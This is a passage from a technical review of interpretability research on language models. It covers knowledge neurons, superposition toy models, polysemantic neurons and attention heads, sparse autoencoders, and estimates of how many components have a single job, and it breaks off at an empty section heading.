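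They tested the causal effect of promotion by holding ten neurons that favour words like "safe" and "thank" at a high activation. On prompts that tend to provoke abuse, toxic continuations fell from 58.5% to 30.8%. The neurons therefore had the effect their top tokens suggested, but the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose from 21.7 to 25.3.

### Knowledge neurons

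Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, made the boldest claim of the period, that a handful of neurons express each fact a model knows. They gave BERT prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is" followed by a blank, and scored each neuron by

$$\mathrm{Attr} = \bar{w}\int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar{w})}{\partial w}\,d\alpha,$$

where $\bar{w}$ is the neuron's actual activation and $P(w)$ is the probability of the right answer when its activation is $w$. The integral adds up the changes in that probability as the activation rises from zero to its actual value. As defined here, the score equals $P(\bar{w}) - P(0)$, which is the probability lost by zeroing that neuron alone.

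For each prompt, the researchers selected the neurons that scored above 20% of the highest score. They worried that some of these were "false positives" that carry grammar or vocabulary instead of the fact, so they wrote several prompts for each fact and kept only the neurons selected for at least 70% of the prompts. They then adjusted the 70% threshold until the average number of neurons per fact was between two and five. The final average of 4.13 therefore reflects the range they chose, and can't be evidence that BERT stores a fact in about four neurons.

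Other results do not depend on that choice alone. Setting a fact's neurons to zero reduced the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. The same interventions on neurons chosen by activation alone changed it by less than 2%. Dai and colleagues also compared activations on different kinds of text from the web, an early check for false positives in what activates the neurons. A fact's neurons had an average activation of 0.485 on text that mentioned both parts of the fact, such as Ireland and Dublin, and about 0.02 on text that mentioned only the first. These averages don't show how often a neuron was active on the wrong text. Two facts of the same kind, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 neurons on average, while facts of different kinds shared almost none.

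So the neurons had a fairly selective effect, but about 70% of the probability remained without them. *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2023) reports larger effects with a different scoring method. Zeroing ten neurons reduced the correct token's probability from 7.1% to 3.4% in GPT-2, and from 21.5% to 9.2% in Llama-7B, a model from Meta. The paper also warns that a strongly active neuron may be raising the probability of a competing token, which is one reason activation is a poor guide to importance.

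A weakness of Dai and colleagues' filter is that it keeps anything the prompts for a fact have in common. For instance, every prompt about a capital has a city as its answer, so a neuron that promotes city names in general could pass. In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested whether the method is specific to knowledge by applying it to grammar. It worked just as well on sentences in which a word such as "this" or "those" has to agree with a noun. It picked out one neuron in BERT shared by "this" and "that", and another shared by "these" and "those".

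Zeroing such neurons shifted the probabilities but rarely changed which answer the model preferred. Niu and colleagues also tested a related technique that edits facts by changing the weights of a feed-forward layer. An edit that makes Rome the capital of Canada, for example, should also make Canada the country whose capital is Rome, but the technique failed tests of this kind. Niu and colleagues concluded that feed-forward layers store patterns in how tokens occur, and that people can often interpret these patterns but they do not amount to knowledge of facts.

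Niu and colleagues object mainly to the label. A neuron that favours singular words over plural ones is still specialised in what it promotes, even if it holds no facts. But they also adjusted their threshold until between two and five neurons remained, so their evidence that grammar is confined to two neurons is no stronger than Dai and colleagues' evidence that a fact is confined to four.

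## Superposition as an explanation of unselective units, from 2022

InceptionV1, an image classifier, has a neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several apparently unrelated things. The usual explanation since 2022 is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons, so features have to share neurons. A feature is a property of the input, such as the presence of a dog's snout or the name of a famous person.

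Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) set out the theory in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained networks small enough to inspect completely, on artificial data whose features they had chosen. They admit that "feature" is hard to define for real networks. Their working definition is a property that would have its own neuron in a sufficiently large network.

### A model with more features than dimensions

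The input $x$ is a list of $n$ numbers, one per feature. Each number is zero with probability $S$, the sparsity, and otherwise falls anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal chance. The model compresses the list into a shorter one of $m$ numbers, $h = Wx$, and then tries to recover the original:

$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^T W x + b).$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the bias $b$ shifts each output up or down. Column $W_i$ of the matrix is the direction that represents feature $i$ in the compressed space. The product $W_i \cdot W_j$ measures interference, which is how much feature $j$ contributes to the output for feature $i$. Training minimises $\sum_i I_i (x_i - x'_i)^2$, where $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$.

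One experiment had 20 features and five dimensions, and each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before. Without the ReLU, the model always kept the five most important features and dropped the rest. With the ReLU, it did the same when every feature was always active. As the features became sparser, it represented more than five of them by letting their directions overlap, beginning with the less important ones.

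The smallest possible case shows why. Suppose there are two equally important features and one dimension. The model can give the dimension to the first feature and always guess the average for the second. Or it can share, storing the first feature as a positive number and the second as a negative one, so that $h = x_1 - x_2$. Sharing causes no error when only one feature is active, but when both are, they partly cancel. If $p = 1 - S$ is the chance that a feature is active, the expected losses work out as

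$$\text{dedicated: } \frac{p}{3} - \frac{p^2}{4}, \qquad \text{shared: } \frac{p^2}{3}.$$

A dedicated dimension is four times better than sharing when both features are always active (0.083 against 0.333), but sharing is about 19 times better when each is active 5% of the time (0.0008 against 0.0160). If the second feature is only a hundredth as important as the first, dropping it is better even at 5%, because sharing would damage the first feature for very little gain. Elhage and colleagues found in both calculations and trained models that the best strategy switches abruptly between ignoring a feature, letting it share a dimension and giving it its own.

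### Five features in two dimensions

With five equally important features, two dimensions and 5% activity, the trained model arranges the feature directions as a regular pentagon, with neighbouring directions 72 degrees apart. If each direction has length 1, the overlap between two of them is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.31 for neighbours and −0.81 for other pairs. The table shows the case where only feature 1 is active, with a value of 1.

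| Output for feature | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap alone | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| With ReLU | 1 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |
| With a bias of −0.31 and ReLU | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ReLU removes 87% of the squared error. The bias removes the remaining interference, but it also lowers the correct output to 0.69. Making every direction about 20% longer and setting the bias to −0.45 brings that output back to 1. Weaker activations still come out too low. For example, a feature with a value of 0.5 now produces 0.28. Training produced a compromise, with a slightly negative bias and slightly longer directions.

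This depends on features rarely being active together. If features 1 and 3 are both active at 1, the bottom row's settings give zero for both and a positive output only for feature 2, which is inactive. When each feature is active on 5% of inputs, 90% of the inputs that contain any feature contain exactly one, compared with 16% when each is active on 50% of inputs.

Elhage and colleagues measure how far a feature shares its dimension by

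$$D_i = \frac{\lVert W_i\rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat W_i \cdot W_j)^2},$$

where $\hat W_i$ is $W_i$ scaled to length 1. A feature with its own dimension scores 1, and each of two features that share a dimension as opposites scores 1/2. In the pentagon every feature scores 2/5, because five features divide two dimensions equally.

### Why neurons are special directions

The two numbers that the pentagon model stores are not neurons in any useful sense. Rotating the pentagon changes both numbers for almost every input but leaves the overlaps, and therefore the outputs, unchanged. Asking whether the first number is selective makes no sense, because the answer depends on an arbitrary angle. Elhage and colleagues say the same of the residual stream.

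A hidden layer is different because it applies its non-linear function to each number separately. ReLU turns the pair (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating the pair by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) again. The choice of axes therefore affects what the network computes. Elhage and colleagues call such axes a privileged basis and reserve the word "neuron" for them. They say that a privileged basis encourages features to line up with neurons but doesn't guarantee it.

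Work on a language model provides some evidence for this. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the units that make Llama 3.1 8B match verbs to their subjects. They needed about a hundredth as many hidden neurons as coordinates of the layer's output, which have no non-linear function of their own.

When Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the hidden layer of their toy model, which had ten features and five neurons, features did line up with neurons. Each neuron represented one feature when features were common. As features became rarer, more neurons represented several, and some models contained both kinds of neuron. Because this model doesn't need the hidden ReLU and bypasses it where possible, they also trained networks to compute the absolute value of each feature, which requires one. These networks could both store features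 and compute in superposition. Elhage and colleagues still call it "very unclear" what carries over to real networks.

### What the theory predicts for precision

Suppose that a neuron is active whenever any of $k$ features is present, and that each is present with the same small probability $p$, independently of the others. The neuron's precision for one of them is

$$\frac{p}{1-(1-p)^k} \approx \frac{1}{k}.$$

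A neuron that fires whenever any of $k$ equally rare features is present has a recall of 1 for each feature and a precision of about $1/k$, so its F1 is about $2/(k+1)$. With five features that each occur in 1% of inputs, F1 is 0.34 and precision is 0.20, which is still twenty times the share of inputs that contain the feature. The same arithmetic would apply to an attention head that served several purposes.

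The precision changes if the features are not equally common. A neuron that responds to one feature found in 1% of inputs and another found in 0.1% has a precision of about 0.91 for the first and 0.09 for the second, so it would look specialised to anyone who tested it only for the first.

Superposition also predicts that the right combination of neurons will be much more precise than any one of them. Suppose neuron A responds to features 1, 2 and 3, neuron B responds to features 1, 4 and 5, and each feature again appears in 1% of inputs. Each neuron has a precision of 0.34 for feature 1, but when both are active, feature 1 is present 96% of the time. A later layer could therefore recover the feature almost perfectly from two neurons that both look unselective.

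### Three causes of low precision

A neuron can have low precision because several unrelated features share it, as in superposition. It can also have low precision because it carries a small part of a feature spread over many neurons, or because it represents one broad concept that the experimenter's labels divide too finely.

Suppose a researcher has 400 passages, 100 each on criminal law, civil law, cooking and football, and scores neurons as detectors of criminal law. One neuron is active on every passage about criminal law or cooking, two unrelated topics. Its precision is 0.5 and its recall is 1. Another neuron is active on every passage about criminal or civil law, which together form a single broad concept, and it has the same precision and recall.

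The remaining neuron is one of a hundred that each carry a weak signal. Its activations follow a bell curve, and on criminal law they average one standard deviation higher than on everything else. With the cut-off at that higher average, it is active on 50 of the criminal-law passages and about 48 of the others, so its precision is 0.51. If the hundred neurons vary independently, their sum would identify criminal law almost without error. Its recall of 0.5 distinguishes this neuron from the other examples, but a recall of 0.5 would not identify the cause in general, because a higher cut-off can lower the recall of any neuron whose activations vary.

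Testing neurons together can reveal a function that many of them share. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) describe six neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that together make the model choose a word starting with a vowel after "an". The model's first choice had an average probability of 0.57 before ablation, and ablating all six neurons changed that probability by 0.42 on average. Ablating any one of them alone did almost no damage.

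A mixture is harder to distinguish from a broad concept, since any mixture can have a label, even if only "law or cooking". Whether a unit counts as a mixture depends on the set of things people choose, as Plaut and McClelland argued about localist codes. Those people may also lack the right concept. A commenter on a blog post about polysemanticity imagined a unit that tracks entropy. To someone who has never heard of entropy, the unit would seem to respond to warmth and, for no clear reason, to the mixing of gases.

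Whether a unit appears selective also depends on the method used to describe it. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) re-examined a unit that earlier work had labelled monosemantic, meaning that it responds to one thing. PRISM, which can give a unit several descriptions, found that this unit responds to several distinct concepts.

A neuron's effect on the output can settle some cases. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active on prompts about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on prompts about the author of the Gospel of John. In both cases the neuron promotes "John". In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. This figure doesn't cover related concepts, however. A neuron that promotes both ")))" and "))))" contributes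 two closely related tokens, so it could pass this test and still have low precision for each of them.

### Rival explanations

Feldhus and Kopf's survey treats polysemantic neurons simply as a consequence of superposition. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, the blog post that prompted the comment on entropy, argues that superposition is one explanation of what researchers observe, and that neurons can be polysemantic without it. The simplest of its three alternatives is that features have enough dimensions but don't line up with the neurons. For example, two neurons can represent one feature as (1, 1) and another as (1, −1). Both neurons then respond to both features, but the features don't interfere because they are at right angles. The other two alternatives are that a network represents features non-linearly, or that it builds representations by composition without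 separate features.

Features could also come to share a neuron by chance. Training starts from random weights, so two features may happen to begin on the same neuron and stay there. If 100 features each settled on one of 1,000 neurons at random, about five pairs would share a neuron, even though at least 900 neurons stayed free. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2023) called this accidental sharing *incidental polysemanticity*.

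*Signal in the Noise* (Gong and colleagues, 2026) reports that two small models shared interference patterns, and that interventions based on these patterns predictably shifted the behaviour of much larger models. Pure chance would produce different groupings in different models, so this counts against chance as the only cause, but it is compatible with superposition. In the toy models, features that rarely occur together tend to interfere with each other, while those that often occur together tend to have directions at right angles. Two networks trained on similar text could therefore arrive at similar groupings.

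The most direct challenge to the theory comes from Nick Cammarata of the startup Goodfire, who helped find the early evidence for it. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), he argues that most apparent polysemanticity comes from what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron extends during training from one pattern to a related one, and then to another. One language neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A researcher who saw only the trained neuron could easily take "iy" and "do it yourself" for unrelated features.

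Cammarata reinterprets the evidence from InceptionV1 in the same way. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, he now thinks the neuron for cat faces and car fronts responds to a V-shaped contour, since V-shaped flames and fox faces also activate it and rounded shapes have the opposite effect. In the circuit that first suggested superposition, a car feature seemed to be spread over several dog neurons. He found this circuit with Chris Olah in 2019, but now says that no later neuron reads out the combination and that he knows of no second published example.

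He also trained InceptionV1 with later improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. He reports that 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret, up from almost none. When he made the network smaller, its neurons covered broader concepts, such as all cars instead of particular kinds, and did not combine unrelated ones. If he is right, a neuron's low precision for taxis would usually mean that the label is too narrow.

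For language models, Cammarata relies on a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B that treats each neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. He warns that these figures depend on what counts as one thing and on which activations are weak enough to ignore. For example, one neuron activates strongly on text about the *Titanic*, but more weakly on topics such as other voyages and steam engines.

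GPT-2 XL, an older model, gives a better comparison with earlier work. A 2023 OpenAI project started by Cammarata labelled its neurons and could interpret about 1.7% of them by the project's most generous measure. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons. The tools and the standard have changed, so the rise doesn't measure how much more selective the neurons are than people thought.

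Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely, and some of its examples still look polysemantic to him. He also worries that a neuron with a readable meaning may do something else in combination with others, as neurons A and B illustrate. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Cammarata's colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others are more cautious than his title. They say that calling a neuron monosemantic can depend on what counts as a single concept, and that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. They therefore look mainly at which earlier parts of the network activate a neuron and which later parts use its output.

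The toy models cannot be used to distinguish superposition from recursive generalisation, because their features are separate numbers that may occur together but never resemble one another. But a taxi and a sports car both have wheels and windscreens, which is a reason for a network to represent them together even when it has neurons to spare. Precision cannot be used to distinguish the two explanations either. A neuron that is active equally often on "iy", "diy" as a word of its own and "do it yourself" has a precision of about 1/3 for each, the same as a neuron that combines three unrelated features. Cammarata's evidence from watching neurons change during training is more useful, although so far it rests largely on his own reading of examples.

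### Sparse autoencoders

If superposition is the right explanation, researchers need a way to recover the features from the neurons that share them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that attempts this. It takes a vector $x$ of the model's activations and computes

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\big),$$

where $f$ is a much longer list of feature activations, and then tries to rebuild $x$ from $f$. Its training rewards accurate rebuilding and also keeps most entries of $f$ at zero. This is roughly the toy model in reverse, since it begins with the compressed vector and looks for the longer, sparse list behind it.

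Arora and colleagues, who found circuits of neurons about as small as circuits of SAE features, list several known faults of SAEs. An SAE never rebuilds the vector exactly, and nobody can interpret the error that remains. A larger dictionary may also split one feature for legal text into separate features for contracts, statutes and court rulings, and no dictionary is obviously the correct one. Labels can therefore still be too fine or too coarse, depending on the size of the dictionary.

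Absorption is a fault in which a specific feature takes over some of the cases that belong to a general one. Suppose an SAE has a feature for words that begin with "s" and another for the word "small". The general feature may then fail to activate on "small". If "small" makes up 15% of the "s" words in a test, the general feature's recall falls to 0.85, but its precision doesn't change. Its description still looks right to anyone who reads only the words that activate it.

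Feldhus and Kopf also cite results in which SAEs did worse than linear probes, simple classifiers trained to detect a concept chosen in advance. SAE features may still be useful for many purposes, but splitting and absorption make them a poor standard for deciding how many features a neuron has.

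## How many heads and neurons do more than one thing, 2023 to 2026

In 2023, researchers began looking for other things that labelled heads and neurons do, first one head at a time and then across whole models. They have not agreed on how to count, and their estimates of the share of single-purpose components range from none to about 90%.

### A head that continues sequences and writes acronyms

Some attention heads raise the logit of the next item in an ordered list, such as "Tuesday" after "Monday". Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, identified them from the model's weights alone. They passed the embedding of "Monday" through the first feed-forward layer and calculated which logits a head would raise if it attended only to the result. The head passes this test if it raises "Tuesday" more than any other day. A successor head is one that passes for more than half of a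 set of numbers, days, months, letters and similar tokens. The researchers found such heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 models with between 31 million and 12 billion parameters.

This test measures a kind of recall. It compares "Tuesday" only with other days, so the head could raise unrelated words more than "Tuesday" and still pass. It also leaves out text with nothing to continue. Successor heads also raise later items more than earlier ones. Given "third", a head tends to raise "fifth" more than "second", although the right answer is "fourth". This resembles the noisy promotion that Rai and colleagues found in bracket completion.

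Gould and colleagues studied what a successor head does in ordinary text, using the highest-scoring one in Pythia-1.4B, L12H0 (layer 12, head 0). They sampled 128 passages of 512 tokens from the Pile, a large text collection. At each position, they replaced the head's direct contribution to the logits with its average and measured how much worse the model predicted the next token.

They then sorted the positions where the head had helped by comparing the correct token with the tokens it attended to most. A position counted as succession if the correct token came next in the list after one of the five most attended tokens, as when the head helped the model predict "B" after "boxazomycin A and". It counted as copying if the correct token was one of those five, and as "greater-than" if the correct token came later in the list than one of them but was not its successor. It counted as an acronym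 if the correct token was an acronym whose last letter matched the start of the single most attended token, as with "AP" after "access points (".

Succession accounted for 38.2% of the head's reduction in loss. Another 28.7% fitted no category, and the remaining third was split between acronyms, copying and greater-than. Acronyms are hard to group with succession, although one could treat succession and greater-than as a single job, moving forward through a list.

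The combination also fits poorly with the theory of superposition, which predicts that features sharing a unit should rarely occur together. Gould and colleagues point out that succession and acronym completion can compete in the same sentence. After "the First Limited Corporation", both "Second" and "FLC" are plausible continuations.

Their categories cover only positions where the head helped. They don't show how often it promoted a successor or an acronym when neither was right, so they don't measure its precision.

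### Every head in GPT-2 Small

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, extended the search to all 144 heads of GPT-2 Small. They trained one SAE per layer. Its input was the averaged value vectors of the layer's 12 heads, laid end to end, before the output matrix mixes them. Each SAE feature has a direction in this space, so its direction also consists of 12 slices, one per head. The researchers measured head $k$'s share of feature $i$ by the length of its slice:

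$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k}\rVert}{\sum_j \lVert d_{i,j}\rVert}.$$

If one head writes a feature alone, its share of that feature is 1, and if all 12 heads write it equally, each has a share of 1/12. For each head, an annotator took the ten features with the highest shares, looked at the text that activated them and the tokens they promoted, and judged whether the features belonged together.

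| Annotator's verdict | Heads | Share of all heads |
|---|---|---|
| All ten features closely related | 14 | 9.7% |
| Related, with one or two exceptions | 8 | 5.6% |
| Two clear groups | 4 | 2.8% |
| Several roles | 118 | 81.9% |

The paper's headline claim that over 90% of heads are polysemantic counts every head outside the top row (130 of 144, or 90.3%). Counting only the bottom row gives 81.9%. Counting every head except those with at most one or two odd features gives 84.7%.

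Some features may seem unrelated to a head's main job only because they are hard to interpret. Kissane and colleagues examined 30 random features from each layer and could interpret only about 80% on average. If every head in the model had just one job, but each of its ten features had an independent 20% chance of being uninterpretable, all ten would look related in only 11% of heads. That is about 15 of the 144, almost exactly the number in the top row. But about 82 heads should then have had one or two exceptions, and only eight did. Uninterpretable features can't explain the result by themselves, though they may have placed a few single-purpose heads in lower rows.

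The result also depends on what the annotator counts as a single role. All ten features of head 5.10 (layer 5, head 10) tracked the topic of the text and promoted related words. The annotator called the head polysemantic because some of the topics were unrelated, but Kissane and colleagues concede that it could also be seen as a general "context" head with one role. The method also doesn't account for how often a head performs each role. It selects features by how exclusively the head writes them, so a feature active on one token in a million can count as much as one active in every sentence.

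The researchers checked one head, 10.2, without using the SAE. Its SAE features had suggested that it copies digits from earlier in the text, as in "Image 2/8" followed by "Image 5/8", and completes web addresses after "pic.twitter.com/". The researchers built an artificial dataset for each task and ablated each head in layer 10 in turn. Ablating head 10.2 hurt performance most on both tasks. The SAE had therefore found two real roles for this head, but this result is weak evidence about the other 129.

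The same method also found a difference between two induction heads in layer 5 of GPT-2 Small that had seemed redundant. Head 5.5 copies after a single matching token, while head 5.1 mostly copies only after a longer match. In random sequences, the share of attention that head 5.1 gave to the token it should copy rose from under 0.3 to over 0.7 once at least two tokens in a row matched. Head 5.5's share was already 0.7 with one. Kissane and colleagues then took natural examples with longer matches and changed a token so that only one still matched. Head 5.1's attention fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's stayed at 0.43.

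### Jobs that several heads share

An attention head can do several jobs, and one job can also be spread over several heads. He, Wang and colleagues (2025) call this combination attention superposition in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*. They cite a constructed example in which two heads together carry out five separate operations.

To look for it in a real model, they trained a replacement for each attention layer of Pythia-160M. The original layer has 12 heads, which can each write in 64 directions. The replacement has about 6,000 "attention units", which can each write in only one direction, and only 64 of them contribute at any token. The replacement is trained to reproduce the original layer's output from the same input, so unlike an SAE, it has to learn which tokens to read from as well as what to write.

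He and colleagues then estimated how much of each unit's output came from each original head, and counted the heads needed to account for more than 90% of it. According to the paper's appendix, about half of the units needed one head, a quarter needed two, an eighth needed three, and the remaining eighth needed more. The main text gives the share of units spread across several heads as about 25%, but by the appendix's count it should be about half. A quarter would match the units that need exactly two heads, or those that need at least three.

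The 90% rule is strict, since a unit that gets 88% of its output from one head counts as spread across heads. Other units are clearly shared. For example, one unit that predicts "you" by induction gets almost equal parts of its output from heads 5.0 and 5.7, both induction heads.

Half of the units belong to a single head, but this is not evidence that heads have a single purpose, because each head has about 250 such units on average (with 6,000 units and 12 heads per layer). Many of these units do parts of the same job, so 250 units could amount to far fewer roles. In Pythia-160M, for example, the list of units has separate entries for induction on last names, on abbreviations and on the fragment "ve". Other units do separate jobs that a head had combined. One promotes the next number in a sequence and another writes abbreviations, and head L12H0 does both in the larger Pythia-1.4B.

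*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* divides a model's weights into learned pieces. Training favours pieces of which only a few matter on any given input, and checks that the model still works when the others are removed in any combination, including combinations chosen to do as much harm as possible. In a model with four layers and 67 million parameters, the paper found that none of the pieces of the attention weights sits in a single head. In the attention layer studied most closely, 15 pieces of the query matrix and 48 of the key matrix, which together determine where heads attend, were in use.

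The researchers call this finding indirect because it rests on the size of each piece's weights in each head. The standard for assigning a piece to a single head is also very demanding, because a piece counts as distributed unless training drives its weights to zero in every other head. One query piece, which responds to forms of "to be" after words like "it" and "there", counts as distributed even though it has most of its weight in one head, some in another and a negligible amount in the rest.

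There is causal evidence that several heads share a mechanism for one behaviour, attending to recent tokens. One head in the layer places about 60% of its attention on the previous token and would normally be called a "previous-token head". But when the researchers ablated a single query piece, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended strongly to them. Ablating any other query piece made no visible difference.

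The same query piece also works with a different key piece to draw attention to earlier punctuation and line breaks. The "previous-token head" takes part in this too, so its label also leaves out part of what it does. The heads seemed to read largely different information from the recent tokens, so they may not be copies of each other, although the researchers describe this evidence as weak.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* uses "superposition" only for layers that perform more operations than they have heads. Several heads can share an operation even in a layer that doesn't meet this definition. They might do so to carry more information than one head can, since each head reads from only a small part of the residual stream.

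### Heads that come close to having one job

Other results from 2026 are evidence for specialised heads. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, scored heads by the ratio of their attention on a target position to their attention elsewhere. In each of three models, a single head stood out for its attention to the previous token. Its ratio was 27,776 in the model with 124 million parameters, 81,792 in the one with 160 million and 23,634 in the one with 410 million.

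The reported ratios don't match the paper's formula, which divides by the attention that a position would receive if the head spread it evenly. With that formula, no head could score above 255 on an input of 256 tokens. The ratios make sense if the divisor is instead the average attention that the head gave to the other positions. In that case, a ratio of 23,634 means that about 98.9% of the head's attention was on the previous token, and 81,792 means about 99.7%. The second head is hardly more specialised than the first, even though its score is more than three times as high, because the ratio grows very fast as attention approaches 100%.

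Previous-token heads are about as specialised as a head can be in what they attend to. But we can't infer from this what they write, or how many later components use their output. Induction heads need information about the previous token, and many other mechanisms may need it too.

Xu also estimates that 17% to 19% of heads do identifiable specialised work. The estimate starts by ranking heads with a score called the participation ratio,

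$$\mathrm{PR} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big),$$

where $p_i$ is the share of a head's output, in squared length, that lies along its $i$-th main direction. A head that always writes in one direction scores 1, and a head that writes equally in 20 directions scores 20. Heads whose score stays high during training rank near the top, because their output depends on what they read.

The highest-ranked heads were then tested for six attention patterns, such as attending to the previous token, the current token or the first token of the text. A head was labelled with its strongest pattern if its ratio was at least 30. In each of the two smaller models, 30 of the 144 heads were tested, and 28 and 27 of them were labelled. In the largest model, 80 of the 384 heads were tested and 65 were labelled. The labelled heads make up 19.4%, 18.8% and 16.9% of all heads in the three models. Only the top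 21% of heads in each model were tested, so the labelled share could not exceed 21%, which partly explains why it is similar across models.

A labelled head may also do other jobs, because a ratio of 30 requires only about 11% of its attention in a 256-token input, and each head gets just one label. In the smallest model, half of the labelled heads got their label for attending to the current token. The figure would also change a lot if the test covered every head. Xu notes that in the largest of the three models and in models with about a billion parameters, at least 70% of heads pass the threshold for attending to the first token, which many heads do regardless of the text.

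The ablations are more informative. Xu trained a model with 51 million parameters on children's stories, with inserted examples that required it to recall a code word from earlier in the text. In one copy of the model, four of the 16 heads in the first layer mattered for this task.

| Heads removed from the first layer | Accuracy on the code-word task | Loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 1.71 |
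| The four identified heads | 15.1% | 1.82 |
| Four other heads | 84.7% | 1.80 |
| All 16 | 12.9% | 3.96 |

The four heads are causally specialised for recall relative to their neighbours, since removing them ruins recall and removing the others doesn't. But removing them harmed the prediction of ordinary text about as much as removing four others did, so they seem to contribute a normal share to general prediction too. They also compensate for one another, as removing only one left accuracy between 60% and 83%. Five further copies of the model, trained from different random starting weights, relied on different sets of heads, mostly in the last layers.

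Induction also depends on few heads in larger models, but the number doesn't simply rise with size. Xu had to ablate two heads to capture the full effect in OLMo 1B, four in a related model with seven billion parameters in total, and between six and eleven in Pythia 1B. Some of the extra heads in Pythia 1B probably combined induction with attention to the first token.

The clearest case of a specialised head comes from a model that writes molecules. In *SMolLM*, Jindal and Ju (2026) trained very small transformers on SMILES, a notation that represents a molecule as a string of characters. In a valid string, the brackets that mark branches must match, the digits that mark rings must come in pairs, and every atom must have a possible number of bonds. Each model has one layer, which it applies eight times to the same text. In the version with 206,000 parameters, removing one head during the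 first pass raised the share of strings with bracket errors by 23 percentage points and left ring and bond errors unchanged. Removing any other head, in any pass, changed the share with bracket errors by less than two points.

Jindal and Ju assign each invalid string to only one type of error, so some strings with broken brackets may have had broken rings too. But if the head had also mattered for rings, ring errors should have become more common among strings with correct brackets, and they didn't. The head therefore passes the removal test on three kinds of constraint.

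In a smaller version of the model, with 53,000 parameters, removing one head in the first pass raised bracket errors by 10 points, while removing any other head changed them by less than two. The paper describes bracket matching in this model as distributed across heads, but the ablations show that it still has a specialist, though a weaker one than the larger model has. It may also have some backup that single ablations can't detect.

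It's unclear how far this result applies to general language models. A head in SMolLM processes only molecules, whereas a head that closes brackets in a general model also processes prose, tables and everything else in the training data. The result shows that training can produce a head dedicated to brackets, but not that it will when the same head could be useful for something else.

### What single neurons respond to

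In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) searched seven Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, for neurons that indicate particular features of the text. They trained classifiers to detect over 100 features, each using only a few neurons. If a classifier does well with one neuron, that neuron carries most of the relevant information. In early layers, many features needed a combination of neurons. In middle layers, the researchers found neurons that seemed dedicated to a broader context, such as French text.

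This design starts from a feature and finds the best neuron for it, so it can easily miss what else the neuron does. The same study has examples of this, and He and colleagues cite it for neurons that respond to many unrelated compound words. Each of these neurons would have low precision for any one compound word.

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) examined which neurons reappear when a model is retrained from new random weights. Gurnee and colleagues compared activations over 100 million tokens in five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random starting point. Between 1% and 5% of neurons had counterparts in the other models that consistently activated on the same text, and these neurons usually had a clear interpretation. This percentage doesn't measure how many neurons have only one job, because a neuron can have one job that no single neuron does in the other models,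 and a neuron with several jobs can reappear if similar training data favour the same combination.

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, ran Meta's OPT models on a large and varied collection of text. In the version with 66 billion parameters, more than 70% of the neurons in some early layers were never active. Many of the others detected particular tokens or short phrases. The percentage of neurons that do one thing therefore depends on whether the count includes these "dead" neurons. If 70% of a layer's neurons are dead and half of the rest do one thing, the single-purpose share is 15% of all neurons but 50% of the active ones.

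Few of these studies counted both false positives and false negatives. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, did so for GPT-4's descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL, which came from OpenAI's 2023 project. They treated each description as a claim that the neuron is active on all text that fits the description and on no other text. Even the highest-scoring descriptions had high error rates. The researchers also found that intervening on the neurons had little or no effect on how the model used the concepts described.

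The choice of description can also make a neuron look less selective than it is. Gould and colleagues looked for neurons in the first feed-forward layer of Pythia-1.4B that help the successor head to count. Many of the 16 most important neurons had activation peaks at every tenth number. If a neuron is active only on 6, 16, 26 and so on up to 96, and these numbers are equally common, its precision is 0.1 as a detector of "16" but 1 as a detector of numbers that end in 6. In Pythia-1.4B, at least two neurons responded to numbers that end in 6.

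### Why the fractions differ

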